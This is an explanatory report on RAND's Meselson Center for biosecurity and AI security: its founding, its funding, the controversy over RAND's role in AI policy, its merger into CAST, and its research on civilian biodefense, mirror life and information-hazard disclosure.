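# The RAND Meselson Center: its founding, its place in RAND and its mission

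## How and why RAND set up the center

The Meselson Center, part of the American nonprofit research organization RAND, worked to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. On 1 October 2025, it merged with RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which studied how AI and biotechnology change competition and threats between states. The merger formed the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), where research on biological threats continues alongside research on AI.

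RAND developed after the Second World War as an adviser to the US Air Force and now works on subjects ranging from defense to schooling. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview with RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, Schneider said RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and over $350 million in annual revenue. Much of that money comes from sponsors, often government departments, who want a particular question answered. Matheny said these sponsors own the question but RAND owns the results.

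RAND's researchers work in divisions, large units that each cover a field, such as health, or serve a client, such as the US Army. The Meselson Center belonged to one of RAND's seven US divisions, Global and Emerging Risks (GER), which deals with threats to civilization and global security. A center is smaller than a division and is usually a subject with a director and some funding. RAND's Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy, for example, launched with the political scientist Miranda Priebe as director and $2.9 million from its first donor, the Charles Koch Institute (RAND, 2020). Staff often move between projects, and Matheny told Schneider that the boss on one project may work for a former subordinate on the next. A RAND center is therefore probably closer to a research program than to a university department.

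Biosecurity, the center's original field, has a narrow and a wide meaning. Narrowly, it means measures against the deliberate misuse of biology, for instance by a state weapons program or a terrorist group. More widely, it means measures against any dangerous outbreak. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, uses the wide sense in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), which counts threats as serious whether they are natural or engineered, intentional or not. One practical reason to use the wide sense is that a respirator or an early-warning system works the same way however an outbreak started, and people may not know the cause in the first weeks.

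### Matthew Meselson and the name

The center is named after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist born in 1930. Biologists know him for an experiment with Franklin Stahl, which showed that when DNA copies itself, each new double helix keeps one strand of the old one. He is also known among arms controllers for his half-century campaign against biological and chemical weapons.

By his own account, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson came to the subject by accident. In the summer of 1963 a friend found him a consulting job at the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He said he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemistry and biology instead. He then visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, where an officer showed him a building for producing an agent in bulk.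 When Meselson asked what it was for, the officer said that biological weapons would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear ones.

Meselson thought this was the best reason to give them up. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it gained if mass destruction stayed expensive. By developing a cheap alternative, it would help create a weapon that anybody could have. An official who cared only about American power could accept this argument without feeling moral revulsion or trusting the Soviet Union.

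The matter took six years to reach a president who would act on it. In 1963 the White House was too busy and handed it back to the agency. Interest picked up when West Germany asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored on its soil. Meselson's papers were already there when the request went up to cabinet level. Meselson also happened to be friends with Henry Kissinger, whose Harvard office was next to his laboratory and with whom he used to have lunch. After Richard Nixon won the 1968 election and picked Kissinger as national security adviser, the two ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

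In 1969 Nixon ended all American offensive biological weapons programs and renounced the first use of chemical weapons. He left undecided what to do about toxins, poisons that living things make but chemists can also synthesize. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. The State Department wanted to renounce them entirely, and Kissinger proposed a compromise that would have banned only toxins made by organisms. Several months after the first announcement, Nixon chose the complete ban, as Meselson had urged in a memo. Kissinger later told Meselson that the memo's technical material had counted for nothing and that Nixon had cared only about a section on the president's authority and credibility.

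It is hard to say how much of this was Meselson's doing. He was 94 when he told the story, and he said in it that nobody can really be sure why things happen. The evidence of his influence is stronger for toxins than for the larger decision of 1969. A copy of his toxins memo survives with an assistant's markings on it, while the 1969 decision had other advocates inside the government.

The American renunciation cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Gronlund (2019), in *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award*, calls Meselson a driving force behind the treaty. An older ban covered the use of biological weapons, and the convention also banned producing and stockpiling them, as the Belfer Center's *Matthew S. Meselson Honored with the 2019 Future of Life Award* explains. States did not agree on inspections. Meselson joined the US delegation at one of the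 later meetings held to add them, but the talks collapsed after the United States withdrew.

His best-known investigation showed what the lack of inspections could mean. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson could go there only after the Soviet Union fell. A photograph in Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) shows him in the city in 1992. He and his colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military research facility in the days before they fell ill, which pointed to an accidental release from the site. They published the result in 1994.

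RAND's reason for choosing the name is not on record. RAND gives none on CAST's web page or in its notice of the merger. It may have chosen the name because Meselson was a working scientist who changed government policy with short papers on technical questions, which is roughly what RAND would like its own researchers to do.

### Matheny, the pandemic and the money

RAND seems never to have published its reasons for founding the center either, so they have to be inferred from the circumstances. The most important is that Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive on 5 July 2022. He came from the White House, where he had led policy on technology and national security. Before that he had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, and had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology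 (CSET) at Georgetown. Congress had appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. When RAND (2022) announced his appointment, it also noted that he had worked at the Center for Biosecurity and had a master's degree in public health. He had therefore worked on both biological threats and AI, which was unusual for someone trained in economics.

RAND was already doing biodefense research when Matheny arrived. On 16 September 2022, ten weeks after he started, he opened a public discussion of biological weapons and the lessons of COVID-19. The speakers included three established RAND researchers and two members of the House Intelligence Committee. RAND (2022) introduced the event with a warning from that year's US intelligence threat assessment that the world's poor preparedness for the pandemic might prompt some adversaries to consider biological weapons.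 On this view, COVID-19 had shown governments how much harm a new pathogen could do to a rich country.

Matheny made a similar point two years later in an essay with the biologist Roger Brent and the RAND adviser T. Greg McKelvey Jr. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) excerpts their argument that the coronavirus was "an unthinking adversary" which probed the world's defenses, and that a thinking one might design something far deadlier. The 2022 event is better evidence of what Matheny had in mind when RAND founded the center, because RAND linked the pandemic to deliberate attack there within weeks of his arrival. The essay came too late to prove what he was thinking at the founding.

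Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended a gift to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he set it aside for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy said the money would pay for policy and technical research on the best ways to improve biosecurity, and for training people to work in the field. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its biosecurity and pandemic preparedness program, made the recommendation.

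The size of the gift is uncertain. Open Philanthropy gave it as $14 million in an early version of its grant page, but a later secondary listing has $16.5 million and a date of May 2023. A top-up would explain the difference, but that is speculation. Only the $14 million figure comes from the funder, and it is about 4 percent of RAND's revenue for one year.

The terms of the gift probably mattered more to a new center than the amount. RAND's researchers usually need a client to bring them a question before they can be paid to answer it, and a government department is unlikely to commission work on a threat it has not yet noticed. A discretionary gift let Matheny choose the subject first. He told Schneider that in 2023 RAND had at least as much unconstrained money, in absolute terms, as in its early days, and he gave foundations much of the credit.

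Open Philanthropy was largely backing Matheny himself. It had already funded CSET while he was building it. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, published the reasoning for a companion gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion, for fellowships and research on emerging technology. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) says that his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed the funder.

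The biosecurity gift very likely paid for some of the Meselson Center, given the match in subject, but neither Open Philanthropy nor RAND appears to have said so. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) names TASP as the center to which Matheny allocated a $6 million gift. The description of the biosecurity gift mentions only "RAND's work to improve biosecurity", possibly because the center did not yet exist, or had no name, when Open Philanthropy wrote it.

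### When the center began

No dated press release announcing the Meselson Center is known, so its founding can only be placed within a range of dates. RAND did issue one when it launched its grand strategy center.

The earliest founding date is July 2022, when Matheny arrived. RAND describes the Meselson Center and TASP as the "inaugural centers" of the GER division, which suggests that the Meselson Center was no older than the division. The program for the September 2022 biodefense event is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It lists none of the three RAND speakers as members of a Meselson Center, and an event on biological weapons, opened by the chief executive, would have been a natural place to introduce a new center. But RAND gave only the speakers' job titles, so the program might have included a member of the center without saying so.

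The main evidence for the latest date by which RAND had founded the center is *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, 2023), a public list of organizations in the field. It includes "RAND Corporation (Meselson Center)" among American groups focused on biosecurity, and its last significant update is dated December 2023. If the entry was there by then, RAND had founded the center within eighteen months of Matheny's arrival.

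This dating is uncertain because the map is a shared online document, open to suggestions from anyone, and the copy used here is from November 2024. Someone could have made small additions before then. The map includes the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, for instance, which formally launched only in February 2024. It also still describes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as active, although the university closed it in April 2024, so nobody can have carefully revised the whole list after that. The RAND entry describes RAND in general and links to RAND's home page. It mentions the center only in two words in parentheses, which somebody could have added at any time.

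RAND therefore most likely founded the center in 2023. That fits the map, and it fits the gift if the May 2023 date is right. RAND could also have founded it in late 2022, or in early 2024 if the map's entry was added late. The Meselson Center was certainly part of RAND's GER division by March 2025, when RAND advertised for biosecurity experts to join it who could also work on information security (*Biosecurity Research Resident*, 2025).

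## The center's place in the Global and Emerging Risks division

RAND created GER, the Meselson Center's parent division, during a fundraising campaign. RAND (2024) reported that the campaign raised more than $466 million and listed the division among the results, along with 18 new centers, institutes and chair positions. RAND's *We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks*, one of the campaign's appeals to donors, argues that people are far better at misusing technology than at governing it. RAND does not seem to have published when it set up the division, but GER probably existed by 2023, the Meselson Center's likely founding year.

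*Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)*, a RAND job advertisement from late 2024, describes the division's subject as the most consequential challenges to civilization and global security. RAND added that these challenges go beyond "the responsibility of any one nation, let alone government or department". Research on such risks therefore has no obvious client to pay for it.

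Most of RAND's other divisions have a government sponsor. The Army Research Division and Project AIR FORCE are named after theirs. The National Security Research Division, one of the largest, provides analysis to government sponsors (RAND, 2026). Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, lists RAND with about $263 million in federal revenue, $171 million of it from defense. RAND says that philanthropy lets it take on questions too large, complicated or novel for its clients. The Global and Emerging Risks division worked largely on such questions.

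RAND also intended the division to be a "crossroads" that drew on researchers from the whole organization. In late 2024 it had four subject centers: the Meselson Center, TASP, the China Research Center and the Center for Climate and Energy Futures. It also ran seven groups that focused on methods, such as forecasting, policy games and causal inference. A board of philanthropic supporters advised it on research areas. GER still had revenue targets, and its managers were expected to help other divisions win business, so it was not wholly separate from RAND's government work.

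### The Meselson Center and TASP

When RAND merged the two centers, it summarized TASP's subject as how "dual-use" technologies, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, affect global competition and threats, and the Meselson Center's as reducing risks.

On paper, TASP began with a focus on international rivalry, and the Meselson Center with a focus on potential harm. If a company releases AI software that designs new proteins, a TASP researcher might ask whether it gives the United States an advantage over China, while a Meselson researcher might ask whether somebody could use it to cause an outbreak, and what would stop them.

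In practice the two overlapped. TASP's founding director, Jeff Alstott, had held a White House post covering both technology competition and technology risks. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography, describes TASP's work in the same two terms. The Meselson Center also did AI work unrelated to biology. RAND's *Sella Nevo* lists ten publications from 2024 and 2025 by the center's director, seven of them about biology. The other three, all from 2024, are about protecting AI systems, mainly against the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned.

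RAND itself did not always separate the two centers' work. In the newsletter that announced the merger, it described four recent studies as the work of both centers, without attributing any to one or the other. The studies covered AI and war, the electricity grid, AI-enabled biological tools and civilian biodefense.

### How Nevo ran the center

Sella Nevo came to RAND from Google, where he led a research group that built a system to forecast floods and warn people around the world. According to edX's *Sella Nevo*, he also taught information security and applied ethics at Tel Aviv University and co-founded a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. He also advised the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. In a 2026 RAND interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, he traced his motivation to an afternoon he spent at 13 with a lonely Holocaust survivor, when he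 first felt he had done something that mattered.

Neither account mentions any training in biology, so Nevo's background explains the center's work on AI security better than its work on pandemics, for which he presumably relied on colleagues. RAND, his employer, credits him with setting a standard for protecting model weights that many leading AI companies now use.

The best description of the center's daily work is a September 2024 job advertisement, RAND's *Associate Director, Meselson Center (MC), Global and Emerging Risks (GER)*, for a second-in-command to carry out the center's research strategy. RAND wrote that the center focused on risks that could affect hundreds of millions of lives, and it named two fields, biosecurity and AI security. Candidates could come from biology, public health, computer science, economics or information security. RAND preferred people eligible for a Top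 Secret clearance and encouraged applicants from the San Francisco area, where several of the largest AI companies are based.

According to the advertisement, the center was supposed to choose projects that had a "theory of change", an account of how the research would reach a particular policymaker and affect a decision. A study of respirators, for example, would need to identify who decides whether to stockpile them and what that person does not yet know. The center combined long research programs with quick answers to urgent requests.

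The associate director would start and supervise projects, help staff them, and review everything the center produced. This was a weak way to catch mistakes, because the associate director would be reviewing projects they had supervised. A quality assurance manager from the wider division also took part and would have been a more independent check. RAND also expected the associate director to spend up to 30 percent of their time on research.

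RAND called the Meselson Center a "20-million-dollar center" and expected it to double in size within a year or two. It is unclear whether $20 million was the annual budget or all the money the center had raised. The answer affects how much the center depended on Open Philanthropy, whose biosecurity gift of $14 million or $16.5 million could have supplied most of a $20 million total but would have covered less than a year of a $20 million annual budget. RAND has not published a later figure showing whether the center doubled, and the merger came about a year after the advertisement.

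### The donors and the dispute over AI policy

CAST's funding statement probably applies to the Meselson Center too. RAND says that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", meaning that researchers often choose the questions and donors fund the work. Governments may commission some of the rest, but RAND gives no percentages.

RAND lists 19 philanthropic supporters of GER as a whole, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Audacious Project, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Several, including Coefficient Giving, Longview and Effektiv Spenden, have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The list does not include amounts, dates or centers, so readers cannot tell from it who funded the Meselson Center.

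Critics object that donors linked to effective altruism gained influence over American AI policy through RAND. The objection became prominent in December 2023, after Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) repeats the main points. RAND had received large sums from groups like Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The order imposed reporting requirements on AI companies that matched the concerns of effective altruists.

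Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charge in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4 of the order, which required developers of powerful AI models to report their training and safety tests to the government. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) had introduced himself to the subcommittee as a senior information scientist at RAND.

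Cruz also pointed to personal connections to AI companies. Matheny had served on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, although Anthropic has said he left in December 2023, before Cruz wrote. Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board. Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media, based on its research for the Department of Homeland Security. That research came from a different division and had no evident link to the Meselson Center.

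RAND did not deny helping with the order. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday also said RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results. An unofficial repost of a Fox News story quotes RAND as saying Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

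RAND's part in the drafting is therefore fairly well established, though its extent is disputed. There is much less evidence that donors told RAND what to recommend. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which covers a similar complaint about Matheny's years in the White House, suggests instead that donors often support people who already agree with them. This fits the gifts to RAND, which Matheny could spend at his discretion. It is only a partial defense, because donors who can choose whom to support have less need to dictate conclusions, and wealthy people's preferences still get more attention.

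A letter from the House Science Committee often appears alongside Politico's story, but it is weaker evidence against RAND. Six members from both parties sent it on 14 December 2023, just before the story came out. They wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose new AI Safety Institute was preparing to fund outside research. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism, and they asked for a briefing on how NIST would award grants. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports this without mentioning RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presents the letter as a worry about groups like RAND.

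Very little of the dispute concerns the Meselson Center directly. Cruz cited TASP's director and never mentioned the center. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, which matches the total of two gifts, $5.5 million that April and $10.5 million that October. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided the October money among a training program, RAND's graduate school, a new China center and a research fund. The fund might have supported some of the Meselson Center's work on AI, but the biosecurity gift was separate, though one listing puts it at almost the same amount.

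The general complaint does apply to the center, since the center very likely drew on the same donor under the same arrangement. Section 4 of the order also covered the center's subject, including AI-assisted biological weapons and the screening of synthetic DNA purchases, and Nevo co-wrote two RAND publications on DNA screening in 2024. He or his colleagues may have had advice to give, but no one from the center is named as a drafter in any of these accounts.

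### The merger and what followed

When RAND announced the merger in October 2025, it said CAST would combine policy analysis with technical expertise to give decision-makers the insight they needed. This does little to explain the merger, because each center already did both. The overlap between them was probably a stronger reason. They were in the same division and both studied AI and biotechnology, partly with money from the same funder. Merging them would make it easier to share staff and avoid duplicate projects. RAND did not mention savings or job cuts.

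Nevo, the head of the Meselson Center, became founding director of the combined organization, CAST. RAND's *Staff* lists four people under him who lead research fields. Bill Zito, the associate director, leads AI policy, and Erich Devendorf leads AI security. Henry Willis leads biorisk and resilience, and Steph Guerra leads AIxBio, RAND's term for the capabilities and risks that arise where AI and biotechnology meet. Two of the four fields still involve biology, although the center's name no longer includes it.

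Four of CAST's eight research areas continue the Meselson Center's work. Three are biological (AIxBio, bioresilience and mirror biology), and the fourth, AI security, continues Nevo's research on protecting models. Computing power, AI's energy needs, and technology policy and governance seem closer to TASP's interests. The last area, "AI Analysts", is an attempt to build AI systems that can do CAST's own research.

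Nevo told RAND that CAST's main role was to bring together people from technology, national security and policy. He said cyberattacks were the most imminent danger from AI, though perhaps not the worst, and called a recent study with recommendations for highly secure data centers especially important. Both topics are part of the AI security work at the center he used to run.

Soon after the merger, in January 2026, GER's head, Jim Mitre, became RAND's chief research officer (RAND, 2026). RAND's advertisement for his successor, *Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, required a proven record of philanthropic fundraising, which shows how much the division still depended on donors. In March RAND gave the job to Matan Chorev, Mitre's deputy and a former State Department official.

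By then GER had shifted its focus further toward competition between states. Alongside CAST and the China Research Center, it had a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, which studies the international effects of AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. RAND's older grand strategy center had also joined the division. RAND's March 2026 job advertisement, *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, still lists the climate center and the forecasting group but omits most of the methods centers of 2024.

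RAND also changed how it described the division. In 2024 it wrote of catastrophic threats to humanity and sought an associate director with expertise in AI, synthetic biology, China or climate. When it advertised the same job in 2026, it wrote of the "national security and geopolitical implications" of global challenges and sought an expert in national security or technology policy. Biotechnology remained part of GER's work, but RAND no longer listed synthetic biology as a qualification.

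## What the mission covered, and where chemical weapons stood

The Meselson Center printed the same mission statement in its publications, including *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025). The center was "dedicated to reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies", and combined policy and technical research to help policymakers "prevent, prepare for, and mitigate large-scale catastrophes".

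"Biological threats" covers natural outbreaks as well as attacks. One outbreak that Patel and colleagues modeled could begin with a single person catching a disease from an animal, and they noted that attackers could speed it up by infecting many people at once. "Emerging technologies" is a broad term, but RAND narrowed it to AI security in the center's 2024 job advertisement, which listed biosecurity as the only other focus.

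The advertisement also defined "large-scale" risks as global risks that could affect hundreds of millions of lives, but it did not specify how severely. COVID-19 clearly met this threshold, but the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak did not, nor would a poisoning by a lone criminal or a measles outbreak in one city. Presumably the center could still study a small event as a warning of a larger one.

A threshold this high makes research harder to check. Nobody has seen an engineered pandemic, so researchers have to assume much of what they would normally measure.

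### Chemical weapons

The mission statement leaves out chemical weapons, although Meselson campaigned against both chemical and biological weapons. RAND used the same terms to describe the center's purpose when it announced the merger, and none of the research areas it lists for CAST is about chemical weapons.

The publications RAND lists for Nevo are all about biology or protecting AI systems. Neither the biodefense report nor the center's 2025 guidelines on what to publish deals with chemical weapons. The center may have done some chemical work elsewhere, and "emerging technologies" could include AI that helps people design toxic chemicals. RAND does not seem to have explained the omission.

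Other parts of RAND did study chemical weapons. RAND's *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2025), a response to President Biden's executive order on AI, assessed how AI could worsen both threats. Patel and colleagues credit it to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Greg McKelvey Jr. was an author of both that report and the Meselson Center's biodefense report, so at least one of the center's contributors had worked on chemical threats.

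RAND returned to the subject after the merger. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) draws on five expert workshops to set out a research agenda on how AI could strengthen defenses and help attackers.

### Civilian biodefense

Patel and colleagues asked whether the United States could withstand an outbreak far worse than COVID-19 before a vaccine was available. They borrowed their method from a 1946 RAND study that worked out what a satellite would need to orbit the earth, 11 years before Sputnik, so they first calculated how much protection people would need and then looked for equipment that could provide it. They left out drugs and vaccines because most work against only one or a few pathogens, and an attacker could design a new one to evade whatever was stockpiled.

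They named Open Philanthropy among their funders. This is the clearest evidence that its gifts paid for work at the Meselson Center, although RAND does not say which gift was used. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

The aim was to keep society running by protecting about 16 million "vital workers", who supply necessities such as food, water and power. A defense succeeded if it kept at least half of them from being incapacitated, a threshold that Patel and colleagues call arbitrary.

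They assumed a pathogen that kills everyone it infects, though they were not confident that such a pathogen is biologically plausible. They also assumed that the government reacts at once, the public obeys fully, no vital worker stays home out of fear or to look after family, and a vaccine reaches everyone 130 days after the first death. The pessimistic assumption about the disease adds a safety margin, but the optimistic assumptions about people remove some of it, so it is hard to say whether the stockpiles they recommend would be too large or too small.

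In the "fast" scenario, a disease spreads through the air from person to person. Infections double every 3.43 days, as they did in China's Hubei province early in the COVID-19 lockdowns. At that rate, infections grow from one worker to 8 million, half of the vital workforce, in about 23 doublings, or 79 days, and the vaccine would arrive about seven weeks too late.

To cover the gap, Patel and colleagues proposed air cleaners and reusable rubber respirators that filter the air both in and out. They estimated that a high-risk workplace needs a combined protection of 100,000, which they got by multiplying three numbers:

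- how many times the wearer's respirator reduces the particles they breathe in
- how many times an infected person's respirator reduces the particles they breathe out
- how many times an hour the equipment cleans the room's air

If respirators reduce particles 200-fold in each direction, together they provide 40,000, and the equipment has to clean the air 2.5 times an hour.

Buying 16 million respirators and 10 million portable air filters within a year would cost about $1.8 billion. Spreading the purchases over three to five years would lower prices and halve the total. The respirator estimate excludes storage and replacing expired parts.

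The 200-fold reduction in what people breathe out is a weak point. A government laboratory study supports the figure for breathing in, but Patel and colleagues assumed that the same respirator would work as well in the other direction if the manufacturer removed its exhalation valve. If the reduction for breathing out were only 20-fold, the equipment would have to clean the air 25 times an hour. The country would then need ten times as many air filters, at a cost of $5 billion to $10 billion.

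Patel and colleagues suggested testing the whole system on fairly isolated military bases by protecting some and comparing how often ordinary respiratory infections spread on the protected and unprotected bases. If the infections still spread on the protected bases, the defenses would need redesigning. Stopping the infections would be less conclusive, because they spread less easily than the imagined one.

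The "silent" scenario adds a long delay before anyone has symptoms. Nobody takes precautions, so infections double every 1.6 days and reach half the population in 44 days. The proposed defense is to read the genetic material in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day and in aircraft wastewater from ten international airports, looking for unfamiliar sequences that keep appearing. Together, the two systems would cost about $260 million a year.

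The target is to raise the alarm before the disease has infected 1 percent of the population, or 3.4 million Americans. If infections kept growing at the same rate, half the country would be infected about nine days later. The respirators would already have to be in storage, and the government would have to act almost immediately. But the alarm would not show how dangerous the new pathogen was, and nobody would look ill, so the assumption that society would respond quickly and obediently is hardest to believe here.

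*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) later compared the cost and speed of three ways of detecting a new disease. Environmental sampling, which includes wastewater testing, was fastest, followed by wearable sensors and then monitoring for unusual patterns of symptoms. Environmental sampling and wearable sensors lost their advantage when the disease was highly transmissible, which is a problem for the silent scenario. Monitoring for symptoms wouldn't help in that scenario either, because there would be no symptoms to detect.

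In the "saturating" scenario, the pathogen grows in the environment until it fills the outdoor air. Patel and colleagues calculated that people would have to cut their exposure about 100-million-fold for a year. They would live in sealed buildings with filtered air kept at slightly higher pressure than outside, so that leaks blow outward. Inside, tents with another layer of filtering would let them eat and sleep without respirators.

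Vital workers would still go outside for about four hours a day. According to the report, their equipment would need a protection factor of more than 43.8 million. The report's equation gives about 14.6 million, and the larger figure seems to come from mistakenly using the 12 hours a day that people spend in the tents instead of the four spent outside. No filtering respirator is likely to meet either figure. Workers would need fully enclosed suits with their own air supply, but Patel and colleagues had no estimate of how well these work in practice.

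The shelter design also depends on the effects of two filters in a row multiplying, which research from the 1970s puts in doubt. Patel and colleagues therefore recommended doing research first. A one-month review of classified performance data on existing military shelters would set the goals for a six-month project costing tens of millions of dollars. They did not estimate the cost of sheltering the whole population.

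For the other two scenarios, they recommended expanding the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, or creating a separate one. States have to request supplies from the existing stockpile and then decide who gets them. A separate reserve could let the federal government send respirators directly to vital workers. Hospitals could also be required to keep enough respirators for 100 days.

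Patel and colleagues concluded that defense against such outbreaks "should not be considered impossible". Their calculations support this fairly well for the fast scenario, where the equipment exists and the cost is modest. They support it less well for the silent scenario, where defense depends on a government acting within days on an ambiguous signal, and least well for the saturating scenario, where nobody knows whether the shelters would work.

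### Mirror life

One possible cause of the saturating scenario is mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image versions of natural biomolecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them. The Meselson Center studied this threat.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from volunteers, published a set of questions to support the center's project. One was whether government agencies in the United States, the European Union or Britain would place mirror biology under dual-use oversight by the end of 2030. The center wanted to identify the scientific milestones and bottlenecks on the way to mirror life, and how regulation might change that path. The initiative put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. It also distinguished mirror organisms from individual mirror molecules,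 which might make longer-lasting drugs. Most of the scientists calling for restraint do not want to stop work on these molecules.

The work continued at CAST. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argued that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. They recommended that the United States commit to never making one, even if it suspects a rival of trying, and that it work with China on shared restraint. They treated countermeasures as a limited fallback. This emphasis differs from the biodefense report's plans for shelters, though a government could pursue both.

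Nevo also co-wrote *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which advises governments to choose analogies carefully and prepare for objections. The danger is difficult to explain to the public because it is hypothetical and the scientists being asked to hold back have done no harm.

### Deciding what to publish

Research like this can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can learn from a report which outbreaks would overwhelm American defenses, and a description of the steps toward mirror life could help someone who wanted to make it. Such risks of harm from spreading true information are called information hazards.

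*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out the center's procedure for deciding what information to release. It cites al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started a biological weapons program in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The program never led to an attack, so it is better evidence that terrorists read scientific journals than that journals are enough to make a weapon.

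The procedure has two forms. The lead researcher fills in the first, of ten questions, before the project gets approval. It asks what hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, and what good it could do. The second form has 16 questions and is due within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint. It asks for scores from 1 to 5 on how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. The team averages the two sets of scores, converts them to whole numbers and finds the matching square in a five-by-five matrix. The square puts the project in one of four risk groups:

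| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Suppose a team wants to count the spare respirators in a city's hospitals. On the first form, the lead researcher says the work might produce hazardous information, because a list of poorly supplied hospitals could help a thief or an extortionist. The benefit is that the hospitals could fix the shortages. The center's leaders approve the project, and on the second form the team's answers average 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which puts the project in the intermediate group. Before publication, the team fills in both forms again in case the work has turned up something unexpected. It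 then publishes the total for the city and leaves out the figures for each hospital.

The matrix works less well for the catastrophes the center cared about most. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that it can give the same likelihood score to chances of 0.01 percent and 1 percent. For an event that would kill 300 million people, those chances mean 30,000 and 3 million expected deaths. They recommend using extra judgment for unlikely but severe events, and sometimes calculating the expected harm directly.

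Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure also relies heavily on self-regulation. The lead researcher, who usually wants to publish, makes the first judgment. The instructions are inconsistent about what happens if that researcher sees no hazard. In one place the process ends early, but in another every approved project must complete the second form. This matters because the second form is a chance to catch a mistake in the first.

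A review board of inside and outside experts can give an independent second opinion on difficult cases. But the center's leaders decide when to convene it and make the final decision, so the board cannot stop a publication.

Without an internal procedure, RAND's donor-funded work would often have had no review, because federal rules focused on laboratory work with certain dangerous pathogens and on federally funded research. The government's biosecurity advisers had admitted that earlier policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. The forms for the internal procedure take less than two hours to fill in at the start of a project.

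Outsiders could judge it better if they knew how often it had changed or stopped a publication. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider releasing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics, but RAND does not seem to have released any for the center. The framework appeared online on 20 October 2025, almost three weeks after the merger, and it is not clear whether CAST adopted it.

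## How AI became central to the agenda

Two concerns brought AI into the Meselson Center's work. AI might help people misuse biology, for example by guiding a terrorist group through making a virus, and somebody might steal an AI model. The two are connected because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief can remove that training. By September 2024 the center had made AI security a focus alongside biosecurity.

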